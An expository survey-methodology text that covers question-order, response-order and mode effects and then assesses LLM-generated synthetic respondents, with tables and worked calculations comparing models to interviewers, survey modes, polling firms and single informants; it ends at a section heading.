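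Choosing answers that end the questions early could distort even factual reports, such as family income. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, interviewers asked one group whether their family income was above $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until they said no. They asked another group the same questions in reverse, starting at $25,000, until they said yes. Only 37.5% of the first group reported an income of $15,000 or more, against 63.7% of the second. Stopping early would lower reported incomes in the first group and raise them in the second. People may also have taken the starting figure as a hint about what was normal.

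### Who satisfices, and on which questions?

Krosnick's theory predicts that satisficing is more common when a question is difficult, when respondents have weaker cognitive skills and when they have less motivation to think. It also predicts that people reading a list will favour options near the top, because they consider those first. People listening to an interviewer should favour the last option, because each new option interrupts their thinking about the one before.

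Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, tested the effect of option order using 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Interviewers read two options to half of the respondents in one order and to the rest in the reverse order. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last. It gained significantly in 19.2% of the experiments and lost significantly in 1.8%.

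The average experiment had 853 respondents, so for a result near 50%, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.4 points between its two halves. A single experiment of that size therefore cannot reliably detect a 2-point shift. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether order favored the first option, the last option or neither.

The researchers rated each question's difficulty by its number of sentences and the length of its sentences and words. The last column of the table shows how much the predicted advantage of the last option grows from the lowest possible difficulty score to the highest.

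| Respondent's education | Average gain for the last option (points) | Increase from easiest to hardest (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 2.89 | 28.1 |
| High school | 2.62 | 21.3 |
| At least some college | 0.57 | 1.0 |

These results fit the theory well. Difficulty made a large difference among people without any college education and hardly any among the others. Order effects also grew by about 0.03 points with each earlier question, or 1.5 points after 50 questions, perhaps because people got tired. But the researchers found no such increase in surveys where at most 20 questions came first.

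People aged 65 or over showed about the same average effect as younger people (2.07 points against 2.21), even though memory tends to decline in old age. Difficult questions affected them more, though. Earlier research had found larger effects among older people. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that education explains the earlier finding, because older Americans in the 1970s had spent less time at school than younger ones.

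Satisficing explains only some instrument effects. Stark and colleagues found that education made no difference to the order effects they studied. That makes sense for evenhandedness, because people have to notice that two questions raise the same principle before they can apply it consistently. Among highly educated, attentive respondents, the order of the answer options would therefore matter less, but the order of the questions might matter just as much. The largest effect of question order above, 36 points, is far larger than the average effect of option order.

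### Survey mode and the wish to look good

Survey mode affects the last step most directly. It determines whether respondents see or hear the options, and whether they give their answer to another person. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. For example, more people say they voted than election returns show. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction* (2007), a study of surveys on racial attitudes, argues that this bias occurs only when respondents want approval, lack privacy and have a clear idea of which answer is desirable.

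Answering on the web gives people more privacy than talking to an interviewer. *Social desirability bias and mode effect*, from ICMA, an association of local government managers, describes a Pew Research Center comparison in which reported satisfaction with family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web. Telephone respondents were also 14 points more likely to say that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination. These gaps do not show which mode was more accurate, because there is no record of people's real satisfaction.

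Survey answers about university grades can be checked against records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, compared recent graduates' answers about creditable and embarrassing parts of their academic careers with the university's files. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. Those who answered on the web reported more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer, with the automated system in between.

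The researchers could use the files, as West and Olson used divorce records, to tell whether web respondents were more honest or were just different people. Most comparisons of survey modes have no such files.

Kreuter and colleagues also found that whether people considered a question sensitive depended partly on their own record. Someone who never failed a course has nothing to hide when an interviewer asks about failures. Suppose 20% of graduates failed a course and a quarter of them deny it. The survey estimate is then 15%, and all of the error comes from graduates who failed. Adjusting every answer by the same amount could not correct this, because most of the answers are already right.

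Privacy reduces social desirability bias but doesn't remove it. In the randomised response technique, a random device determines whether the respondent answers the sensitive question or another one, and the interviewer never learns which. In a 1976 study cited by Kalton and Schuman, 35% of people charged with drunken driving failed to report it under this technique, compared with an average of 48% under ordinary methods. The technique also makes estimates less precise, because some of the answers are to the other question.

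### Is there an attitude to measure?

Some opinions, unlike grades or criminal charges, may not exist until someone asks about them. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have known about, and 30% of respondents gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as an option, the figure fell to 10% or less.

Political scientists have interpreted such results in two main ways. Christopher Achen (1975) argued that people hold fairly stable attitudes which surveys measure badly, partly because the questions are vague. On this view, each person has a true value, and the wording, order and mode each add error to its measurement. "Forbid" and "allow" are like two thermometers that give different readings in the same room. The view implies that a researcher should look for the more accurate question or combine the answers to several.

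John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people hold a mix of often conflicting considerations on most political questions, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind rather than by reporting a ready-made answer. In one of their tests, interviewers asked people what they had been thinking about as they answered. Many mentioned reasons on both sides, and people with more conflicting reasons were more likely to change their answers in a later interview.

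Suppose a woman has ten considerations about a policy, six in favour and four against. Three come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. She will say yes about 67% of the time, and if two interviews are far enough apart to be independent, she will give the same answer in both only about 56% of the time. Now suppose an earlier question always brings one of the opposing considerations to mind. She will then say yes only if the other two are both favourable, which happens about 42% of the time. The question order has made her more likely to say no than yes, although her considerations haven't changed.

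*Do Surveys Provide Representative or Whimsical Assessments of the Economy* applies Zaller's account to views about the economy and compares the influence of survey design to that of media coverage and political campaigns. On this account, the questionnaire briefly makes some considerations easier to recall than others, as a news story does.

The reporters experiment fits the second view better, because the earlier question gave respondents a good reason to change their answer. Small shifts towards the last option look more like ordinary error, since hearing an option last is no reason to prefer it. Reasoned changes and ordinary error can both occur in the same survey.

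If attitudes are fixed, bias is the difference between an estimate and a real quantity, even when nobody can observe that quantity. But if people construct their answers on the spot, the woman in the example, who says yes 67% of the time in one questionnaire and 42% of the time in the other, has no single true answer. The true value is then a convention, and "bias" means only the difference between answers under one set of conditions and another. Kalton and Schuman reach a similar position on practical grounds. They write that split-ballot experiments on opinions can show that answers depend on the question but usually not which version is best.

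Many analysts therefore trust comparisons between groups more than overall percentages. They assume that wording, like the interviewers in Kish's studies, has little effect on the gaps between groups. Stark and colleagues' order experiments strongly supported this assumption. Kalton and Schuman are more cautious about it. The question about jobs supports their caution, since the gap between men and women depended on whether respondents saw a list.

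Researchers can repeat these experiments on language models and compare the shifts in synthetic answers with the shifts in human answers, even where nobody knows the true opinion. To judge a synthetic percentage, they must first choose which human survey it should match. On satisfaction with family life, a synthetic sample that matched Pew's telephone result exactly would differ from Pew's web result by 18 points.

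## Which part of a survey does the language model correspond to?

Survey researchers reduce interviewer variance by using more interviewers, but making more telephone calls does not remove the bias of telephone interviewing. The right remedy for a language model's bias therefore depends on which part of a survey the model corresponds to. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) compares differences between models to interviewer effects. A model could also correspond to a survey mode, a polling firm or a respondent, and each comparison implies a different effect of adding models or personas.

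### One interviewer for every persona

If models are like interviewers, each shifts the answers by its own amount, and these shifts vary around a common mean. Averaging over many models would cancel most of the variation, whereas using only one model is like having the same interviewer conduct every interview.

Suppose one model answers as 1,000 personas and ρ is 0.02, as in the earlier example with human interviewers. The design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, so the effective sample size is 1,000/20.98, or about 48. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points, compared with 3.1 points if the answers were independent.

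| Models | Personas per model | Total answers | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20.98 | 47.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200.98 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.98 | 200.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.98 | 505.1 |

The effective sample size from a single model cannot exceed 1/ρ = 50, however many personas the researcher adds, because every answer contains the same shift.

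The value of 0.02 for ρ comes from human interviewers, and a study with one model cannot produce its own estimate. Estimating ρ requires comparing the averages from different models. With only one model, the data cannot separate the model's shift from public opinion, because both are part of the same average. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that running the model again does not remove its difference from the population. Adding a second model makes an estimate possible, but a very poor one, since Groves and Magilavy found such estimates unstable even with 30 to 40 interviewers.

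Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested whether averaging over models helps. They gave 16 models from six developers 961 questions from seven survey programmes, and asked most of them to estimate the percentage of people choosing each option. They expressed each model's accuracy as the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error. The models matched samples of 6 to 23 people on these surveys, and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training. A ceiling of 50 people is therefore generous for most models. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a sample of 23 has a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

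Together, the 16 models were worth about 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone, even though the researchers chose the weights that suited these questions best. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the 16 would have been worth 207 respondents.

The design effect formula explains why, when applied to models instead of answers. If all models have errors of the same size and the errors of any two have correlation *c*, averaging *k* models is equivalent to averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) models with independent errors. With *c* at 0.8, 16 models are equivalent to only 1.23 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 1.25. Bang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 between GPT and Claude models of similar accuracy. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

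The models scatter around a common mean, but that mean is often wrong. In this they resemble an all-white team of interviewers surveying black respondents. Some of the shared error may come from the surveys, since a biased poll makes every accurate model look wrong in the same direction.

### A survey mode with a fixed shift

Researchers choose between a telephone survey and a web survey, or measure the gap between their results and adjust for it. They don't average the two in the hope that their biases cancel. If a language model is like a survey mode, it shifts the answers by a fixed amount, and researchers must calibrate it against real people's answers.

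*Answering the persona, not the person* provides some evidence for this. The researchers had two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 European Social Survey participants from 28 countries. Gemini's average answers differed from the human averages by 0.44 standard deviations, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. For example, 33.2% of people said they were "quite interested" in politics, but Gemini gave this answer for 79.7% of personas and GPT-5-mini for 88.6%. Subtracting each model's average shift on each question brought its answers much closer to those expected from people with the same characteristics.

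This correction needs human answers to the same question, and a shift measured on one question may not apply to another. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who found that the direction of the bias varied unpredictably from topic to topic. If a model overstates support for one policy by 8 points and understates support for another by 5, applying the first policy's correction to the second increases the error from 5 points to 13.

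Human mode effects also differ between questions, but researchers can often predict their direction. For example, people admit embarrassing facts more readily on the web than to an interviewer. Without a similar rule for language models, a researcher has to calibrate every question separately.

### A polling firm with a house effect

Survey researchers call a lasting difference between polling organisations' results a house effect. Tom Smith's *In Search of House Effects* (1978) investigated the problem after the Harris poll and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, produced different results on confidence in leaders. If one firm conducts a survey this year and another conducts it next year, a change in opinion is hard to distinguish from a house effect.

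*Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) defines a house effect as the bias that comes from a firm's methods and practices. House effects can occur even when firms use the same wording and target the same population, according to *The importance of house effects for repeated public opinion surveys*. The 2017 paper also notes that firms release little information about the assumptions behind their polls. AI developers are similar to polling firms in this respect, because they too make many decisions that users cannot see.

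Election forecasters estimate house effects alongside other errors. Leaving aside changes as election day approaches, the model in *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) splits a poll's error into three parts:

poll error = firm's lasting bias + bias shared by all firms in that election + error of the individual poll

In the house-effect comparison, a language model's developer corresponds to the polling firm, and the survey question corresponds to the election. If the comparison holds, the developer's effect on the results will be large and stable, so researchers can estimate it from past surveys and subtract it from new results.

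Comparing developers or models with one another is not enough to estimate the bias of any one of them. *Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling (preliminary report)* (2008) could likewise estimate one polling agency's bias only relative to another's. Forecasters solve this problem by using election results, but they still need many polls from each firm. The 2017 study of polling bias had an average of 41 polls per pollster, and 15% of its polls came from firms with too few to estimate a house effect.

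Surveys of real people could serve as a check on language models, as election results do for polls. A model's answers to thousands of benchmark questions measure the bias of only one release. The bias is stable only if it persists when the developer replaces that model.

Most studies of synthetic respondents report only one version of each model, so they cannot show whether a bias is common to a developer's models or specific to that version. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses a design suited to this question, comparing successive releases within 10 product lines on one fixed benchmark. It notes that a deployed model's behaviour can change between versions without any announcement, and not always in the same direction.

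The correlations between GPT and Claude suggest that much of the error is common to all developers' models, so subtracting a house effect would not remove it. Election forecasters face the same difficulty with errors common to all polls. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) examined how a forecast of the 2016 presidential election would respond to such an error. The forecasting model had no information about the error, so its response depended on its designers' assumptions.

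### One informant guessing about a thousand people

Household surveys sometimes let one adult answer for everyone at an address. If a language model is like a respondent, it is like that adult, and a thousand personas are one informant's guesses about a thousand people. Adding personas would show the informant's beliefs in more detail without adding respondents, and the differences between personas would reflect how much the informant thinks groups differ.

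The European Social Survey experiment supports this account. The researchers used the human data to estimate the expected answer from someone with each persona's characteristics. Real people's answers had a correlation of only 0.44 with this expected answer, because people with the same characteristics often disagree. The models gave typical answers more consistently, with correlations of 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. But their answers correlated at just 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the actual people they were playing.

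The researchers estimate that even someone who knew the expected answer for every persona would have reached only about 0.44, so those low figures do not simply mean that the models guessed badly.

*Answering the persona, not the person* compares the models to a judge who works from a few cues. When the researchers left out the most influential characteristic, the next most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. GPT-5-mini's answers varied between repeated runs, but only 12% as much as answers vary among people with the same characteristics.

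If a model is one informant, asking it directly for the percentage who support a policy should work about as well as having it play many supporters and opponents. Bang and colleagues found that a panel of 16 personas did not consistently beat a direct estimate. This fits the prediction, but a larger panel might represent the population better.

### Where published frameworks place the model

Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) adapt the total survey error framework to synthetic respondents in *Total Simulated Survey Error*. Hou and Wang describe the adapted framework, TS2E, as covering errors of measurement and representation throughout a simulated survey and attributing them to stages in the design. Sen, Ahnert and colleagues applied it to vote choice in the 2024 American National Election Studies and found that including attitudes such as party identification and ideology in the persona had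 the strongest and most consistent effect on performance.

As with GPT-3's early results, a good score may come more from the persona than from the model. Peng and Yang cite work by Yang and colleagues in which models predicted votes well mainly because they were given people's party or ideology, and did much worse without it. A researcher with only demographic information therefore cannot rely on tests that used richer personas.

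The choice of model could belong under either measurement or representation. Argyle and colleagues used real people for representation and GPT-3 for measurement, which puts the model under measurement. But a model trained on little text from some groups may be unable to reproduce their views however the researcher asks. That resembles a sampling list that leaves people out, which is an error of representation.

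Peng and Yang place the model under representation. They sort seven sources of bias into three tiers:

| Tier | Sources of bias |
|---|---|
| Representational | Persona, model, training data |
| Procedural | Prompt, generation and selection of answers, measures used for evaluation |
| Interactional | Combinations of these, and unknown sources |

This does not fit well with their comparison between models and interviewers, because interviewers mostly cause measurement error. It also splits model-induced response bias between two tiers, since they discuss temperature together with the prompt and the generation of answers. A researcher who switches models and has to use a different temperature changes both tiers, and the resulting shift could come from either change or from the combination.

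Hou and Wang instead treat the model release as part of the protocol, along with the question wording, option order, the way the program selects its output and the treatment of refusals. They recommend revalidating the results whenever the model changes. This approach is closest to treating the model as a survey mode. It is the safest of these approaches because it does not assume that a developer's next release will have the same bias, but it requires new human data each time.

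### Observations that would separate the four

A language model can correspond to more than one part of a survey. The election model in *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) has separate terms for house effects and for the difference between telephone and internet polls, because a polling firm can have its own bias whichever mode it uses. Researchers would likewise want to know how much of a language model's error resembles a house effect and how much resembles a mode effect.

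| Comparison | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | The average of many models is much more accurate than the best one | Adding models barely improves accuracy |
| Survey mode | A model's shift on a question stays the same when researchers repeat the survey with new people | The shift changes from one survey to the next |
| Polling firm | Successive releases from one developer share a bias that other developers' models lack | Each release has a new bias, or all developers share the same one |
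| Respondent | A direct estimate is as accurate as the average of 1,000 personas | The personas produce a clearly better estimate |

One experiment could collect all of this evidence. *House Effects* (Smith, 1981) describes how the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies included several identical questions in 1980 so that researchers could compare the two organisations. Researchers could likewise give the same personas and questions to several releases from each developer, and ask every release for the percentages directly. They would need fresh surveys of real people as a benchmark, because older results may be in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues found that their best model was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, whose results are widely available, but no more than 79 on any of the other six survey programmes.

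## How much do the answers change when the model changes?

Researchers can measure the effect of the model by giving several models the same personas and questions. For any one question, the models' error splits exactly into a part they share and a part that separates them:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance between models

Suppose 48% of people have a favourable view of a politician, and three models give estimates of 60%, 65% and 85%. Their average is 70%, so the shared error is 22 points. The models typically differ from their own average by about 11 points, and the typical total error is about 25 points. A researcher without the human figure can measure only the 11-point spread. Averaging the three models removes that spread but does not reduce the 22-point shared error.

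### Errors for particular groups

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins, which are synthetic respondents whose personas each contain detailed information about one particular person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions an earlier study that made twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again, a twin with a relative accuracy of 85% matches 68% of their answers.

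Pew's twins did less well. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, found that besides making large errors for Republicans and Black adults, the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The last two errors would occur if a model gave every member of a group that group's most common answer. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans supported a policy, such a model would report 100% and 0%. With groups of equal size, its overall estimate would still be correct at 50%, so a test of the overall percentage would not reveal the problem.

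*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics that included health, crime and politics. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Sometimes two models misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Switching models can therefore change which groups a synthetic survey gets wrong, and in which direction.

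Overall, the models' estimates for groups were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's average answer. That benchmark is hard to beat when groups give similar answers. If 52% of men and 48% of women support a policy, using 50% for both produces an error of only 2 points. But a model that is less accurate than the average is of little use to a researcher who wants to know how groups differ, because the average contains no group differences.

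Verasight checked synthetic answers for the whole population, for demographic groups and for individual people. In the results FlowingData quotes, the error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of President Trump. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

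### Nine models and two candidates

When asked about the 2024 US presidential election, models nearly agreed on one question and differed widely on another with almost the same wording. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used a dataset of nearly daily answers from the campaign to compare nine versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models with five polls. Each model predicted what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. The models were given no personas, so each acted as a single informant about the whole electorate.

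| | Kamala Harris | Donald Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the error | Every model too favourable | Depends on the poll |
| Size of the error | About 10 to 40 points | Mostly 5 to 10 points |
| Agreement between models | Poor, with some above 80% and a median near 60% | Highest and lowest only about 10 points apart |

All the models overestimated how favourably voters viewed Harris, but by widely varying amounts. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted that more than 80% would view her favourably, when polls found opinion almost evenly split. The errors on Trump were small enough to raise doubts about the benchmark. The models put him lower than Gallup and Quinnipiac did but higher than the other three polls, so part of the apparent error was disagreement between pollsters. The models were also predicting voters' answers, whereas three of the polls covered all adults. That difference could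 explain a few points of error, but hardly the 30 or so by which GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o overestimated Harris.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on a decade of text about public attitudes to Trump but only a few months of text about Harris as a candidate. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models with internet access were not consistently more accurate. New polls on Harris appeared throughout the campaign, and a model that searched for them should have answered more accurately.

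Some models refused to make predictions for one or both candidates. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer about Harris but answered about Trump, so the table's two columns don't cover exactly the same models.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may predict polls better. The contrast between the candidates is still informative because the two questions differed only in a name. It is consistent with the unpredictable errors that Boelaert and colleagues call machine bias. A model's errors can average close to zero over many questions even when the error on each question is large.

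### Thirty-seven models as the same employees

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the study with the model that nearly always answered 2, Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė also report a much larger comparison. They used 68 questions about work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change, which 263 Lithuanian employees had answered in the spring of 2020. They selected 100 of these employees and had 37 models answer as each of them. The models came from all the major developers and included releases up to the middle of June 2026. They were given a profile with details such as age, gender, education, position and type of employer, but none of the person's answers.

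The researchers summarised the resemblance to the real data in a score from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted average of five parts. *D* and *C* each count for a quarter of it, *R* and *M* for a fifth each, and *G* for the remaining tenth:

- *D* (distribution) is high if the model used each answer option about as often as people did.
- *C* (correlation) is high if questions that went together among people also went together in the model's answers.
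- *R* (reliability) compares how consistently people and models answered the questions about attitudes to change.
- *M* (mediation) concerns a chain of relationships. Employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. The strength of this indirect effect was 0.16 among the employees, and a model that misses it by 0.5 or more gets no points for *M*.
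- *G* (group differences) compares groups such as managers and other staff.

For comparison, the researchers also scored the real answers of the same 100 people and answers from a statistical baseline that uses no language model. The baseline records how often the other 163 employees gave each answer and how strongly answers to different questions went together, then draws random answers that match both patterns.

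| Source of the answers | Score | *D* | *C* | *R* | *M* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Statistical baseline | 0.824 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Lowest model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.586 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Average of all models' answers | 0.560 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

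The best model only matched a baseline program with no background knowledge of work or Lithuania. The baseline did, though, use 163 people's answers to the same questions, which the model did not have, and it could not be built for a questionnaire that nobody has answered yet. But giving the models examples of real people's answers did not help them close the gap. A simple classifier could also distinguish nearly all synthetic questionnaires from real ones, even those from the highest-scoring models.

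About 0.20 of the 0.23 gap between the best and the lowest model comes from *M*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer than MiniMax M3 to the distribution of people's answers, but it greatly overstated the indirect effect. *M* is an unreliable basis for a ranking, because the real answers of the same 100 people scored only 0.71 on it. A sample of 100 gives an imprecise estimate of an indirect effect. With 0.71 for *M* instead of 1.00, MiniMax M3 would have scored about 0.756 and dropped out of the top five.

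The score is also a poor guide to which model will be useful. In another test, the researchers used each model's answers to create a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then applied it to real employees. A formula based on human answers explained 28% of the variation in performance. Formulas from four of the 37 models did about as well, but those from 20 others, including MiniMax M3, were less accurate than predicting average performance for everyone.

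### Agreement between the models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each model's answers for similarity to every other model's. The scores averaged 0.73, while the median model scored 0.71 against the employees. They conclude that the models are too alike for a researcher to gain much by combining them, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from that average. One group of employees compared with the rest scored about 0.83, so two models typically resemble each other less than two groups of employees do.

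Pairs of models from the same developer scored 0.77 on average, and pairs from different developers scored 0.73. If each developer had a house effect, as polling firms do, the difference should be larger. Most models formed one large cluster that included models from all the major developers, and the five models outside it were no closer to people.

The average of all 37 models, in the last row of the table, scored lower than any single model. This is limited evidence against combining models, because much of the result comes from how the researchers combined them. They averaged the models' answers for each employee separately. If one model answers 2 for an employee and another answers 4, the average is 3, so extreme answers disappear and the employees look more alike. Taking some respondents from each model would avoid this. Bang and colleagues' study is more relevant to estimates of population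 percentages. They found that 16 models together were worth hardly more than the best one.

Whether averaging helps depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail in each profile, such as manager to non-manager, and ran the model again. The table compares the resulting shifts with the differences between real groups, and adds two other measures. The first three rows are in standard deviations of people's scores.

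| Measure | People | Typical model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers compared with others | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| University compared with secondary education | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.64 |
| Tendency to agree, relative to people | 0 | 0.24 | −0.54 to 1.26 |
| Indirect effect on performance | 0.16 | 0.42 | below 0 to 1.19 |

The difference between managers and others is nearly all scatter. The average model was almost exactly right, but a researcher who picked one model could have got less than half the real difference or more than twice as much. Here an average over many models would help a great deal. (The human figure for education is much less certain, because only 15 of the employees had no more than secondary education.)

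Estimates of the indirect effect varied between models but also shared an error. All but one of the models produced a positive effect, as in the human data, but the median estimate was more than two and a half times as large as the human effect. Averaging the estimates would therefore give the correct sign but would not remove the error in size.

Almost all the models shared other errors. An employee's answers to different questions typically varied by 1.19 points around their own average, while a model's varied by only 0.79. The models chose the ends of the scale less often than people did and the middle more often. They also blurred distinctions between related traits. By a standard test, a third of the pairs of traits were too hard to tell apart in the human data, compared with two thirds in the models' answers, and only one model matched the human rate. Combining these models would not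 correct such errors, because hardly any of them errs in the other direction.

### What share of the variation comes from the model?

To calculate ρ for language models instead of interviewers, researchers need a design in which every model handles every case. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, used such a design for a different task, scoring documents. They had seven models from seven developers read the same 1,946 transcripts of company executives answering financial analysts' questions. Each model rated every transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and integrity. Unlike in an opinion survey with synthetic respondents, no model played a person, and the text contained all the information the models needed.

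The researchers split the variation in scores into three parts:

| Source of variation | Average share |
|---|---|
| Differences between texts on which the models agree | 34.4% |
| Some models giving higher scores than others throughout | 33.4% |
| Models reacting differently to particular texts | 32.2% |

The middle row corresponds to ρ, so ρ is about 0.33. For interviewers, it is typically below 0.02. At 0.33, the average score from one model would have an effective sample size of at most 1/0.334, or about 3, however many texts the model scored. The value of ρ may well be smaller for opinion questions, because survey options such as "strongly agree" are less open to interpretation than sentiment scores. A sentiment score of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 has no agreed meaning, so each model applies its own standard.

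These shares also show what averaging over models can achieve. To rank texts correctly, it doesn't matter whether a model scores everything too high. The reliability of a ranking based on *k* models is therefore

34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/*k*)

which is 0.52 for one model and 0.88 for seven. For the scores themselves, a model's general tendency does matter, and the reliability is

34.4 / (34.4 + (33.4 + 32.2)/*k*)

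or 0.34 for one model and 0.79 for seven. Boustanifar and Mansouri's calculations for the separate measures agree with this. With all seven models, rankings reached a conventional standard of 0.80 on 10 of the 13 measures, but the scores themselves did so on only five. Most surveys aim to estimate a level, such as the percentage in favour of a policy, so they are in the less favourable position. Both formulas also ignore any error that all seven models share.

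The 13 measures differed widely from the average. The texts accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment scores but only 13% in integrity scores. Models sometimes gave different ratings for political risk even when they mentioned the same evidence. In one call, executives of the retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs might affect prices. OpenAI's model rated the political risk at 0.75 because of the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but rated the risk at 0. Across all the transcripts, two of the seven models rated political risk at exactly 0 more than 99% of the time, while the others rated it above 0 in 12% to 42% of transcripts.

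More precise instructions didn't make the models agree in this study. For one measure, the researchers told the models to count specific items such as names, dates and sums of money, and to divide by the number of words. Differences between the texts accounted for only 4% of the variation, the lowest share for any measure. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for one model to 100 for another, and the models' word counts ranged from a tenth of the true number to more than twice that number. When the researchers substituted the correct word counts, which a computer can easily supply, the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.47, but the models still disagreed about what counts as specific.

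When both models in a pair were more confident than usual, their rankings agreed slightly less, with an average correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.52, so the models' confidence did not help identify the reliable scores. More advanced models disagreed less than the inexpensive ones in the main test, but a substantial gap remained.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also related each model's scores to the change in the company's share price around the call. For sentiment and uncertainty, the relationship had the same direction with every model, but its size differed by up to 60%. For some other measures, changing the model could reverse the direction or determine whether the relationship was statistically significant.

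Agreement between models did not guarantee accuracy either. The models agreed most on sentiment, with an average correlation of 0.85, but their average sentiment score correlated at only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. Word counting is crude, and the models may well measure tone more accurately. The high correlation between them doesn't show that they do, because they would also agree if they all made the same errors.

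### Changes over time

Developers can update a model without changing its name, which is one possible reason results shifted over three months in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*. That study used an early version of ChatGPT, and later evidence suggests that results can be much more stable, at least over short periods.

*Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a test in which Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, each with a new sample of real people. In parallel, they generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could become very close to their own earlier results without becoming equally close to the human ones. Three weekly waves leave little time for a model update, so the test doesn't rule out larger changes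 over several months. It does show that getting the same result from a repeated synthetic survey is weak evidence that the result is right.

*Plausible but Not Valid* found similar stability between runs. When the models answered repeatedly, most were at least as consistent as people who answer such a questionnaire twice, but a few were much less consistent. The average answer to a question differed by only about 0.05 points between two runs of the same model.

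The daily predictions about the 2024 election show changes over a longer period. Parikh and colleagues report that many models gave the same figure for Harris for several days and then switched to another. GPT-4o's prediction for Trump never changed during the campaign, while a version of Claude with internet access changed its prediction almost every day. A constant figure is no use for tracking opinion, and changes are hard to interpret because the model may have retrieved new information or its developer may have updated it.

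Changes between named releases are easier to notice but no easier to predict. In the Lithuanian comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.74, down from 0.79 for Opus 4.7, and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 0.64, down from 0.71 for GLM 5.1. A company that surveys synthetic customers every quarter could therefore see an apparent change in opinion after an upgrade, and the newer answers could be less accurate.

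Researchers can avoid this problem by staying with the old release, but only while it remains available. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not rerun four of their 37 models for a follow-up test because the service they used had withdrawn them or kept limiting access. Anyone can download two of the four, Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, so a researcher could keep a copy and repeat the survey on exactly the same model years later.

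## Do larger or more heavily trained models answer more like people?

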